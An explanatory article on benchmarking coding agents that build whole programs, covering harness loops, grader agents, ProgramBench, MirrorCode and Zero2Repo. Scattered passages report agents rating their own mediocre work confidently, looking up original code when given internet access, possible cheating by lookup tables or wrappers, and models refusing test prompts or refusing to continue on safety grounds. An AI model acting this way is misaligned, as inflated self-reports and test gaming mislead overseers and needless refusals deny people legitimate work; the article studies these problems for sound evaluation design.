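# How much working software coding models produce from open-ended prompts, and the role of grader agents

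## What an open-ended prompt asks for and who judges the result

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can run commands and edit files on a computer in a loop. For some time, programmers mainly used these agents to repair or extend existing code. Increasingly, they give an agent a sentence or a document and get back a complete piece of software some hours later. An open-ended prompt is a request of this kind, which names the result and leaves the architecture, and often the scope, to the agent.

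It is hard to tell how much of the resulting software works. The agent usually reports that it has finished, but if the request is vague enough, two reasonable people can disagree about whether it has. To judge the results, researchers and companies have tried written tests, human users and, more recently, a separate AI agent that checks the first one's work.

### Inside a session

A language model by itself produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into action. It supplies tools and memory, assigns roles when several agents work together, and sets the rules for stopping. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. Codex combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request into one long text, which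 it sends to the model. The model replies with either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text, and sends it all back to the model.

The model can go through hundreds of these rounds as it plans, writes files, tries to run them, reads the error messages and revises. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the growing record with a condensed version when it passes a set length. The session ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes its closing message, and nothing in this basic loop checks whether that message is true.

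A test of "an agent" is always a test of a model and a harness together, as the engineers behind Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* point out. The same model may do better or worse in another harness, so a score means little without both names. (The evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks and grades the outputs, is a separate piece of software.)

A harness can also split the work between several agents, often the same model under different instructions. An optional planner expands a short prompt into a specification, and a builder writes the software. A grader agent evaluates software it did not write. An engineer at Anthropic calls the builder a "generator" and the grader an "evaluator". Luan (2026), at the coding-agent company Factory, calls them the "implementer" and the "validator" in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*.

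### From one sentence to a program to copy

Suppose someone wants a calendar tool, and a user later enters an event that repeats every month on the 31st. Who decides what happens to that event in February depends on the prompt.

The most open request is a single sentence, such as "build me a calendar." The Anthropic engineer used a prompt of about this length to get a maker of 2D retro games. With the calendar request, the agent chooses whether the calendar runs in a browser or a terminal window, whether several people can share it, where it stores events, and whether events repeat at all, so the February question may never come up. A planner narrows the builder's choices by giving it a detailed document, but that document records the planner's guesses about what the user wants. Anthropic's planner had instructions to be ambitious about scope, and a planner like that might well add features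 to the calendar that nobody requested.

A product specification gives more detail. For *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) prepared 100 concise specifications for web applications, written in the language of a customer with no technical background. A calendar specification in this style might list monthly repeating events, a month view and an email reminder the day before an event. It would probably not specify what happens in February to an event that repeats on the 31st, and it would leave the screens and layout to the agent.

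Further along the scale, the specification also fixes the interfaces, the exact points at which other programs or a user's commands reach the software. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent two documents. The first lists the required behaviour, with boundary cases and failures for each feature. The second fixes the names of functions and commands, their arguments, what they return and which errors they raise. For the calendar, the first document might state that a monthly event skips any month without that date, and the second might fix a function called `add_event` with a title, a start date and a repeat rule. One of the actual tasks is to write a parser for TOML, a format for configuration files. The caller must be able to supply a converter for decimal numbers without affecting how the parser reads integers. The interface document names the argument `parse_float`,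 and a test supplies an exact decimal type and checks that 0.1 comes back as exactly 0.1. The agent still chooses the algorithms and how to organise the code.

The least open-ended tasks give the agent an existing program to copy. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) supplies user documentation and a reference program that the agent can run but whose source code it cannot read. One of its 200 tasks is calcurse, a calendar for the text terminal. If the documentation doesn't cover February, the agent has to think of the question, enter a test event and see what happens. Whatever the reference program does counts as correct, even where its programmers made a mistake.

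This scale covers only how much freedom the agent has over what the software does. The order is different for freedom over how to write it. ProgramBench completely fixes the software's behaviour, but the agent still picks the programming language, the data structures and the division into modules. Tran and colleagues start from much looser descriptions, yet they prescribe the web framework and the database system, because otherwise the finished applications differed too much to evaluate consistently. Calling a benchmark "open-ended" is therefore ambiguous, because the term could refer to either kind of freedom.

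### The more open the prompt, the vaguer the standard

Anthropic's rule of thumb for a good test task is that two experts, working independently, should agree on whether a result passes. The one-sentence calendar prompt fails that rule. One expert might reject a calendar without repeating events while another considers it a good small tool, and neither would have misread the prompt. Supplying a reference program to copy avoids this dispute but makes the task less realistic, since most people who want a calendar built do not already have a finished one.

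*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to give agents vague requests but judge the results against a firm standard. The researchers worry that if an evaluator just writes a vague request, a failure may reflect the request rather than the agent. They start with real open-source projects that they can run and whose behaviour they can record, derive a full requirements document from each, and then remove details in stages. The full documents average 6,764 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the vague requests average 276. The researchers use the same tests at every stage. To recover the missing details, the agent can ask up to 16 questions of a second model that plays the customer and can give only answers the researchers prepared in advance.

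The design settles what counts as correct, but it also changes what the test measures. A builder that picks a sensible rule for February without asking will fail if the original project used a different one, even though a real customer might have been happy with either. A low score can therefore come from poor questions as well as poor programming. For some purposes, question-asking is the right thing to measure. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking whether an agent asks or guesses when a prompt leaves too much out.

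With an ordinary product specification, the evaluator has to restrict which tests are allowed instead. Tran and colleagues allow a test for a feature only if the specification states the feature or a qualified engineer would see that it clearly follows. That rule probably excludes a February test, or at least makes it debatable, and the evaluator checks less of the program than a user will eventually encounter.

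### Four meanings of "working"

People who report that an agent's software "works" may mean different things. The weakest claim is that it builds, meaning that the source code compiles, the program starts, and the web page loads. Everything else depends on this, so Tran and colleagues check it first and fail an application on every count if it never becomes reachable. But a calendar that opens on an empty month and does not respond to clicks would still pass this check.

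A stronger claim is that the software passes tests, which are small programs that supply an input and compare the output with the expected one. Evaluators normally score the software with hidden tests, which the builder never sees. Yang and colleagues say in ProgramBench that any finite test suite covers only part of a program's behaviour, and that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

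Another question is whether a user can complete the intended tasks. For the calendar, this means creating an account, adding a weekly appointment, moving one occurrence, signing out, and coming back to find everything in place. The sequence can fail even if each step works on its own. The Anthropic engineer found that applications from earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them.

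Software can do all of this and still be hard for others to change, so the last meaning is that others can maintain it. Peng and colleagues note that functional tests cannot distinguish a sound design from one that hard-codes a narrow set of answers. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making agents extend their own earlier code. In one task, the agent writes a search tool for Python files, and later requests add other programming languages. An agent that hard-coded Python into every part of the first version then has to rewrite much of it.

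They also compute two measures of the code itself, and withhold both from the agent. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion captures how far the complexity has piled up in a few large functions. Each function gets a "mass",

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

where cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Take a calendar with one 100-line function of complexity 20 and ten 16-line functions of complexity 2. The large function has mass 20 × 10 = 200, the small ones have 2 × 4 = 8 each, and erosion comes to 200/280, or about 71%. These are indirect measures, since a high figure predicts trouble for the next programmer without showing it. The repeated extensions come closer to direct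 evidence.

Announcements of large agent-built projects often give the number of lines of code, but that number measures none of the four. A program of a million lines may fail to compile. Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly ten times as many lines as the original projects contained and GPT-5.5 about one and a half times as many, yet the two passed almost the same share of tests. Luan describes an agent-built copy of GDAL, a tool for processing map data, that reproduced most of the tested behaviour in 115,000 lines, while the original has roughly 600,000 lines reachable from its command line. Extra lines can even be a flaw, because duplicated code adds lines and makes later changes harder.

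### Tests, people and grader agents

Anthropic groups the graders that can apply these standards into code, people and models. Code, which mostly means tests, is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time. But tests are brittle. One that expects "2026-10-07" will fail a calendar that prints "7 October 2026", even if the specification didn't set a date format. People handle such cases easily and can tell when a screen is confusing, but they are too slow and expensive to click through hundreds of applications for each new model.

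A grader agent falls somewhere between the two. It can open the calendar in a browser, add an appointment through whatever interface the builder provided, and judge whether the result matches the request. It can also read the source code and assess the design. But its verdicts may vary between runs, and they need to be calibrated against human judgement. Anthropic recommends deterministic checks where possible, models where the task requires flexibility, and people to validate the rest.

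Builder agents routinely grade their own work, but they tend to be lenient. When the engineer at Anthropic had agents evaluate their own output, they tended to praise it confidently even when the quality was plainly mediocre. Factory's *missions architecture* attributes this to accumulated context, since the reasoning that led an agent to write the code also inclines it to confirm that the code is right. A fresh grader lacks that context, but it is still a language model judging a language model's work, and the Anthropic engineer found that separating the grader from the builder did not by itself remove the leniency.

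### Feedback during the build and scoring after it

A grader agent can send its findings to the builder, which then changes the software, or it can score the software once it is finished. Anthropic's evaluator initially did the former. It used the running application, graded each stage of the build against set thresholds, and sent the builder a detailed list of faults if any grade fell short. Tran and colleagues' browser agent only scores finished software, following steps that the researchers wrote beforehand. Zero2Repo, by Yang and colleagues, uses no model judge. It runs hidden tests in a fresh, offline copy of the environment and never returns the results to the agent.

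A grader that gives feedback during the build is part of the harness, so runs with and without one test different systems even if the model is the same. Its approval is also poor evidence that the finished software works, because the builder kept revising the software until that grader was satisfied. For this reason, Luan separates feedback during the build from final grading. Factory's validator writes its own test cases and reports groups of faults during the build, but the builder never sees the cases, on the grounds that it would soon start working to pass any it could see. The final program is then graded once on a different, hidden test suite.

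Mistakes also have different effects in the two positions. If a grader inside the loop gives a false pass to a calendar that loses appointments, the fault stays in the product, though an independent final test may still catch it. If the final scorer makes the same mistake, the software is no worse, but the published figure is too high. An over-strict grader inside the loop can make the builder rewrite correct code, while an over-strict final scorer only makes a working program look broken.

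## Scoring a program rebuilt from its observed behaviour

Copying an existing program is the easiest kind of whole-program task to score automatically, and researchers have built two large benchmarks around it, with results that look contradictory. In April 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, announced MirrorCode, which it funded and developed with the research organisation Epoch AI. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Less than a month later, *ProgramBench* reported that none of the nine models tested had fully rebuilt any of its 200 programs.

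Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on ProgramBench and 56% on the full version of MirrorCode. Most of that gap probably comes from what each test gives the model to work with.

### From a repository to a set of hidden tests

For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues start with open-source repositories, which are public collections of a project's code. They look for projects that produce a standalone program, mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++. A coding agent then compiles the source code into an executable, a file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The agent is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness.

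An agent also writes the tests. It can read the source code, the documentation and any tests the developers wrote. It runs the original program on many different inputs and turns the results into tests. For calcurse, the terminal calendar, a test might add an event that repeats every month on the 31st, ask for the February entries, and compare the text the rebuilt program prints with what calcurse prints. The tests check only behaviour visible from outside the program, such as its printed output, the files it creates, and its exit code (a number that signals success or failure). The agent measures line coverage, the share of source lines that run at least once during testing, and writes more tests for the lines the tests missed.

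The last step is to prepare the builder's starting material. An agent removes source code and anything else that reveals the implementation from the repository, leaving the user documentation. The researchers copy the documentation and the executable into a fresh environment, so that no files left over from compilation reveal the design. They set the executable's permissions so that the builder can run it but not read its contents, which blocks tools that reconstruct source code from a compiled file. They also supply images and other unusual input files that a model could not reasonably create. The builder has no internet access, because models that had it often looked up the original code.

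The builder then submits source code and a script that compiles it, and the researchers run the hidden tests on the compiled program. The 200 tasks have 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per task. The original programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635.

### Checking the tests

A test suite can pass programs that don't work, or fail programs over details the builder couldn't have known. Yang and colleagues looked for both faults.

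Across 100 of the repositories, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, against 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Many of those projects have no serious tests of the whole program, so the researchers also picked out twelve that do. On these, the generated tests averaged 62.2% and the developers' tests 66.1%, with the generated tests doing at least as well in six. The paper says that all but two of the twelve projects came within ten points, but its table shows larger gaps for four (Doxygen, FFmpeg, lazygit and Typst, where the gap is 19 points). The generated tests' coverage also varies a lot between programs, and is around 40% for calcurse, a calendar program.

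High coverage is of little use if the tests don't check what the code did. For example, a dummy program that does nothing would pass a test that checks only whether the program finishes without an error. The researchers therefore built an automatic checker that flags tests that check only the exit code, search for a very short piece of text, or accept any of several answers. The test-writing agent then has to revise them. The checker reduced the average share of a task's tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The researchers then deleted the remaining tests that the dummy passed, along with any that the original program did not pass every time.

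Overly strict tests are harder to rule out, because the agent that writes the tests can read the source code and the builder can't. Aiming for high coverage may make the problem worse, since the lines that ordinary tests miss often serve obscure features. Yang and colleagues reply that the builder can run the original program with any input, so it can discover any behaviour that a test expects. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation.

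*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an apparent counterexample from the task based on seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. According to the critique, the hidden tests cover two seqtk subcommands, including `kfreq`, that appear nowhere in the material the builder receives. Being able to run the program doesn't help much if the builder has no reason to try those subcommands. In the extreme case, a program might behave differently only when someone enters a secret phrase, and a builder could experiment forever without finding it.

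If the critique is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case. A single undiscoverable test makes a full pass impossible for that program, so the highest achievable score on ProgramBench is probably somewhat below 100%. But undiscoverable tests do much less to explain why models so rarely passed even 95% of the tests. On a task with 770 tests, a builder can fail 38 and still reach 95%, so a couple of secret subcommands usually wouldn't prevent that.

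One commenter on the critique was also alarmed that a task listed 79 tests, about a tenth of its total, as ignored because the original program had failed them. This seems less serious, because the clean-up step is meant to remove such tests. Still, a high count suggests that the test-writing agent made many mistakes or that the program's output varies from run to run.

### No full passes, and then a few

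In the May 2026 paper, each of the nine models made one attempt at each task in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues count a task as resolved only if the program passes every hidden test and they find no cheating. No model resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks (six programs), Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach 95% on any task.

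A full pass is a very demanding standard. If a rebuilt program had a 99% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all 770 would be

0.99^770 ≈ 0.0004,

or about one in 2,300. At 99.9% per test it would still be only 46%. Real failures tend to come in clusters, because one bug can break many related tests, so full passes should be more common than this calculation implies. It does show why a score of zero is compatible with programs that mostly work.

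However, only 207 of the 1,800 runs passed at least 75% of their tests. The models did better on small utilities such as gron and fzf than on large systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, and the same tasks tended to be hard for all of them. Individual results can still be erratic. The same LessWrong commenter noticed that Opus 4.7 passed 2.9% of the tests on one task while Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.5%, and suspected that something was broken. Each model had only one attempt at the task, so a single fault that stopped the program from starting properly could produce a gap like that.

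The paper's headline result held for less than a week. By 11 May, the leaderboard that Yang and colleagues maintain listed GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and in the same harness, as having resolved one program (0.5% of tasks). It passed at least 95% of the tests on 27 programs (13.5%), compared with six for Opus 4.7 in the paper. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, adds in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 solved the program at two reasoning settings, in C at one and in Python at the other. The notes to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2*, an interview with Yang, identify the program as cmatrix, which fills a terminal window with falling characters. Cmatrix is far simpler than FFmpeg, but solving it refutes the claim that the whole benchmark is impossible.

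By September 2026 the best scores were higher again. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) ranks that model third of 66, with a score of 7.00%, plus or minus 1.81 points, at its maximum-effort setting. This fits 14 full passes in 200 tasks, which would give a standard error of 1.81 points. Vals AI runs the benchmark itself, so its settings may differ from those of the official leaderboard. The claim that no model can rebuild any of the programs is still several months out of date, although one of the strongest models available did not fully pass about 93% of the tasks.

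Some reported scores are much higher. AnotherWrapper, a site that compares models and their prices, listed Fable 5.1 at 87.6% on "ProgramBench" on 1 September 2026, and described the test as rebuilding a program "across a 1M-token window". That can't be the same measure as the 7%. It may be an average share of tests passed, or the score on a variant of the benchmark, so comparing it with the zeros from May doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved.

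A ProgramBench score published under the name of the earlier Claude Fable 5 may describe the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8, with a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

### Short programs and early stops

The rebuilt programs are shorter than the originals and organised differently. For a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues examined only the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines of code, while the median original had 3,068. The originals' median is well below the benchmark's overall median of 8,635 because the successful runs were mostly on smaller programs. The rebuilt programs had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the originals, and the models tended to put all or most of the code in the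 top-level folder.

The models also wrote fewer, longer functions than the originals had. Opus 4.7 wrote a median of 39 functions where the originals had 133, and its functions averaged 29 lines instead of 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro went further, with 10 functions instead of 63 and an average of 42 lines instead of 26.

Some of the missing lines are probably missing features, since a program could fail a quarter of its tests and still enter this comparison. The rest may be a matter of taste, since a small program in one file can be readable, and the original may contain years of code for old systems that the tests never run. Models also don't always write shorter programs. Peng and colleagues found Opus 4.8 writing far more code than the original projects contained. Long functions are more worrying because SlopCodeBench's erosion measure penalises them, but ProgramBench did not test how hard the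 code was to modify.

The agent submitted its program voluntarily in 98.1% of the runs. Nearly all the others ran out of time, and just one reached the step limit. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and wrote almost all of its code in one go. In 39.5% of its runs, it never modified an existing file. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands and revised its files much more often. It cost an average of $27.09 per task, compared with $0.33 for GPT-5.4.

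Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the models had done all they could. They stopped with much of the program missing or wrong, and they didn't have the hidden-test results that would have shown this. Without those results, an agent has to invent its own checks, and Luan argues that checks invented during the work tend to leave out whatever the agent never thought to build. An agent that doesn't know a calendar can export its events, for example, won't test the export.

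### MirrorCode

MirrorCode gives the builder the same starting material, also without internet access. The full version, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June, has 25 command-line programs as targets, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

The biggest difference is that the builder can see most of the tests. Epoch AI draws hundreds or thousands of test cases for each program from the original developers' tests, real-world data and cases written with the help of a language model. On average, it withholds 34% of them from the builder. The builder can use a tool to run its current code against the visible tests any number of times without ending the session.

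If all the tests were visible, an agent could pass without writing a real program, by submitting a table that maps each test input to its expected output. The hidden tests prevent this. Epoch AI also scores the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't submit a wrapper that calls the original. To test these defences, the researchers explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness.

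To pass, a rebuilt program must reproduce the original's printed output and error messages character for character on every visible and hidden test. Epoch AI also assigns the builder a programming language. The options include Ada, in which models have seen much less code than in a popular language such as Go.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* also allows far more spending per attempt than many software benchmarks, which it says set limits between $1 and $10 even for tasks that would take a person weeks. Its best-known example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. One attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human intervention. Epoch AI cites that run to show the size of the budget, but its length alone is not evidence that the result worked.

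The gotree rebuild also fell short of Epoch AI's own 100% rule. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI acknowledges the shortfall but considers the copy nearly perfect. Under ProgramBench's rule, the same result would have counted as another zero.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the overall solve rates from the June release: 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Leading models from a year earlier would have reached about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

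According to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Gotree must be one of those four. No run scored above 99% on the remaining four programs. This count is more flattering than the solve rate because one success by any model in any language is enough.

The results for the largest programs are less clear. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the "Large" group, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that models rebuilt large programs. The two may be using "large" differently. One of Clark's examples is qsv_select, which has 87,000 lines of code but only selects and reorders the columns of a table. Presumably most of those lines belong to the wider toolkit it comes from. A program like that is fairly simple to imitate despite its line count. Pkl, a configuration language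 from Apple with 61,000 lines, is harder to imitate because the builder has to reproduce the behaviour of a whole language.

The June scores are also becoming dated, since Anthropic has released stronger models than Opus 4.7. Epoch AI keeps an updated leaderboard, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the June ones, and the same model could score lower on it. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which most models can rebuild, and uses the 15 medium and large ones in two languages each. It allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, whereas the paper allowed 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs and set no time limit. The 19-day run would have exceeded the leaderboard's limit.

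MirrorCode may not stay useful for long. Clark calls it "perhaps a little too easy". In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of METR's measurements, someone involved in MirrorCode said that models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark during its development.

### Why the same model scored 0% and 56%

The main differences between the two tests, as they stood when Opus 4.7 took them, are these:

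| | ProgramBench (May 2026) | MirrorCode (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the builder can see | None | About 66% on average |
| Programming language | Builder's choice | Assigned |
| Limits per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens except on large programs, no time limit |
| Full pass | Every hidden test | Every test, visible and hidden |
| Opus 4.7, full passes | 0% | 56% |

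The pass rules can't explain much of the gap. Both benchmarks require every test to pass, and MirrorCode's tests are if anything stricter, since they require an exact match, while a ProgramBench test may only check for certain text in the output. The assigned languages should also make MirrorCode harder.

Program size explains at most part of these failures. A model's failure to rebuild FFmpeg in six hours is unsurprising, but half of ProgramBench's programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, considerably fewer than gotree. Opus 4.7 failed at least one test on every one of these smaller programs too, including those with only a few hundred lines.

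The difference in budgets does not explain the difference in results, even though the gotree rebuild cost about 66 times the average of $3.81 that Opus 4.7 spent per task on ProgramBench. Opus 4.7 never reached the ProgramBench time limit and in many cases submitted its work with hours left, so raising the limit to 19 days would have changed nothing.

This leaves the visible tests as the most likely main cause. The builder can learn from them what the task covers, including rarely used commands it might never have tried, and can see when it isn't finished. An agent that sees 40 failing tests has something specific to fix, and after each fix it can check whether it has broken anything else. A large budget is then useful because the agent has a reason to keep working. On ProgramBench, the builder has to guess which inputs matter and compare the outputs itself.

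The choice of programs probably matters as well. Epoch AI says it knows its tasks contain enough information to be fair, which is much more practical to check for 25 programs than for 200. Yang and colleagues generated their tasks with an automated process, and the seqtk case suggests that some unfair tests got through. Nobody yet knows how much each factor contributes. Finding out would require giving the same model the same programs with and without visible tests, and then varying the budget.

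MirrorCode's score is more relevant to a company that is replacing an old program and has thousands of recorded inputs and outputs, while ProgramBench's is more relevant to someone who has the old program and its manual and expects the agent to work out the rest.

### What copying leaves untested

Having an original to copy removes much of the difficulty of building software. The original's designers have already decided questions such as whether a calendar should have shared events and how it should handle February, so the builder only has to discover their decisions. The tests check whether the copy matches the original, so a builder that improves a confusing error message fails the test for that message.

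Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ProgramBench ignores speed, memory and disk use. A rebuilt program could take a thousand times as long as the original and still get a good score if it finished each test. Such a slow copy of a tool like FFmpeg, which people use to process large video files, would be useless.

Neither scoring rule checks security. The tests compare behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, so a program could pass every test and still let an attacker use a specially made file outside that set to overwrite memory or run commands on the user's computer. A faithful copy might also reproduce a weakness in the original, and that behaviour would count as correct.

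The scores don't measure maintainability either. Yang and colleagues measured the code's structure separately, but those measurements don't affect a model's rank.

Even for the behaviour they cover, the benchmarks test only a sample. One suggestion in the discussion of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* is to replace the fixed list of tests with an opponent, a second model that would read the source code of both programs and look for an input on which they differ. The builder would fix each difference, and the copy would pass once the opponent could find no more. This would make it harder to pass by luck, but the score would depend on how well the opponent could find faults.

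## Scoring software built from a written description

When the agent has no original program to run, the written description has to contain everything the tests will check. Benchmarks moved toward this kind of task gradually. DevBench (2024) split software development into steps and scored each one as a separate task. Commit0 gave agents the skeleton of a Python library to fill in, and none could reproduce a full library. NL2Repo-Bench (2025) gave agents a specification and an empty folder, but it covered only Python.

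Zero2Repo, from October 2026, extends the empty-folder test to six programming languages and gives no credit for partial success. (Yang and colleagues here are Pei Yang's group, not the one behind ProgramBench.)

### Two documents and an empty folder

Each of Zero2Repo's 17 tasks comes from an existing open-source project, such as Click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, or git-lfs, which handles large files in Git. Nine tasks are in Python, and the rest are in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. Language models read each project's code, documentation and tests, then write the product requirements and the interface document. They also rename the project, so Click becomes "Optlyn", although a builder may still recognise it.

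These documents go into much more detail than a customer would. In the TOML task, for example, the parser must raise an error if the caller's decimal converter returns a list, and that error must differ from the one for invalid TOML.

The builder has two hours and can write and run its own tests. It can't reach code-hosting sites or install the original package, and a scan after submission checks for code that imports that package. To submit, the builder must write a one-line file in a set place, and ending the session doesn't count. The test software copies only the builder's folder into the offline test environment and doesn't install or compile anything before running the hidden tests. A program that relies on a package installed elsewhere on the machine will therefore fail, even if it worked during the session.

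### Trying the tests on good and bad programs

Language models also draft the hidden tests, so Yang and colleagues check them against a reference implementation, which is the original project adapted to the new names. It must pass every test. If it fails one, the test probably requires something the real software doesn't do.

They also run the tests on programs that should fail: a working program with a specified behaviour broken, an empty or hollow project, and a program that uses a forbidden shortcut. The tests must reject every one. ProgramBench's dummy program was a simple version of this check, but a program with one deliberate fault is much harder to catch than one that does nothing.

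These reviews found that one set of tests accepted a program that broke an explicit rule against input and output. In another task, the programming tools given to the builder included the original software, so the builder could have looked up the right answers there. The researchers fixed the faults and repeated the checks, which took up to four rounds for each of the first 11 tasks. A person then spent one to two hours inspecting each task.

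Neither kind of trial program can show that the documents contain enough information for the builder. The reference implementation comes from the original code, so it will follow a rule even if the rule is missing from the documents. Yang and colleagues check for this separately by having a strong agent attempt the task and then reviewing whether every behaviour the tests check is documented. That review relies on judgement, and a mistake in it would make the task unfair in the same way that critics reported for ProgramBench's seqtk task.

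### Fifteen tasks out of seventeen

Yang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with one counted run per task. GPT-6 Astra in Codex fully passed 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode passed 14. The two weakest combinations passed one each. Overall, 134 of the 306 runs (44%) passed fully.

This is far above the 7% that Claude Fable 5.1 scored on ProgramBench a month earlier. The main reason is probably that Zero2Repo's documents describe the behaviour the tests check, while a ProgramBench builder has to find much of it by experiment. The tasks also differ in other ways, and many of Zero2Repo's source projects are well known. The Zero2Repo results don't include Fable 5.1 because it sometimes refused to continue on safety grounds while the researchers were building the tasks.

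Four of the models ran in two harnesses:

| Model | Full passes out of 17 | Full passes in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 (Codex) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 (Claude Code) | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 (Claude Code) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 (Codex) | 6 |

Changing the harness moved the score by up to three tasks, but no harness was best for every model. Opus 5.5 did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in OpenCode. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra passed four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode, and five tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, with one run per task, they can't separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation between runs.

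With only 17 tasks, the scores are also imprecise. If the tasks were a random sample of similar work, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's true pass rate in Codex would run from about 66% to 97%. The cost differences are much clearer. The 17 runs cost $80.57 for Astra in Codex and $195.69 for Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed seven tasks for a total of $3.36.

### Near misses and runs without a verdict

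The 306 runs ended like this:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed every hidden test | 134 |
| Failed, but passed at least 90% of the tests | 95 |
| Failed, and passed less than 90% | 26 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without a submission | 19 |
| Reached a limit on the length of the model's reasoning | 3 |
| Hidden tests interrupted | 1 |

More than half of the 172 failures were near misses, and 23 of those passed at least 99% of the tests. Both of GPT-6 Astra's failures in Codex were near misses. It passed 505 of 507 tests for a program that reads and writes YAML, another configuration format, and 308 of 320 for a set of navigation filters.

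No combination passed the navigation task, although one came within four tests of passing. The task may be hard, or the documents may omit something that a few tests require. Yang and colleagues haven't yet traced individual failed tests to their causes, so the reason is still unknown.

Another 51 runs, from only eight of the 18 combinations, never got a complete verdict, so they provide almost no evidence about the quality of the code. Qwen3.8 Max is the extreme case. All six programs it submitted passed every test, but it ran out of time in ten other runs and ended one without submitting. Its score of 6 out of 17 is therefore mostly a result of slowness, and a longer time limit might raise it considerably. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 15 minutes per task in Codex, so a longer limit would probably make no difference to its score.

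### Full pass or pass fraction

A full pass and a pass fraction can give very different impressions of the same program. Take the calculation used for ProgramBench, but with 500 independent tests. At 99.9% per test, a program's chance of a full pass is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61,

and at 99% per test it is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007.

The expected pass fractions are 99.9% and 99%, which would look almost identical on a leaderboard. The better program fails half a test on average and gets a full pass about three times in five, while the other fails five tests on average and gets a full pass less than once in a hundred attempts. A full pass is also less likely on a longer test suite for a program of the same quality, which matters for Zero2Repo because its tasks have between 80 and 585 tests.

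Because one bug can fail many tests at once, real results aren't independent, and this can change the chance of a full pass a lot. Suppose the 500 tests fall into 50 groups of ten, and a single piece of code decides whether all ten tests in a group pass. If each group has a 99% chance of passing, the expected pass fraction is still 99%, but the chance of a full pass rises to

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

If two programs are each expected to pass 99% of their tests, the chance of passing every test could be 0.7% for one and 61% for the other, depending on how their faults cluster. Evaluators therefore can't work out the pass fraction from the full-pass rate or vice versa, so it helps to publish both.

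Different agents may also share a fault. GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Opus 5.5 in both its harnesses each failed two of the 507 YAML tests. The matching counts would be quite a coincidence if the failures were unrelated, so the documents may contain a rule that is easy to miss.

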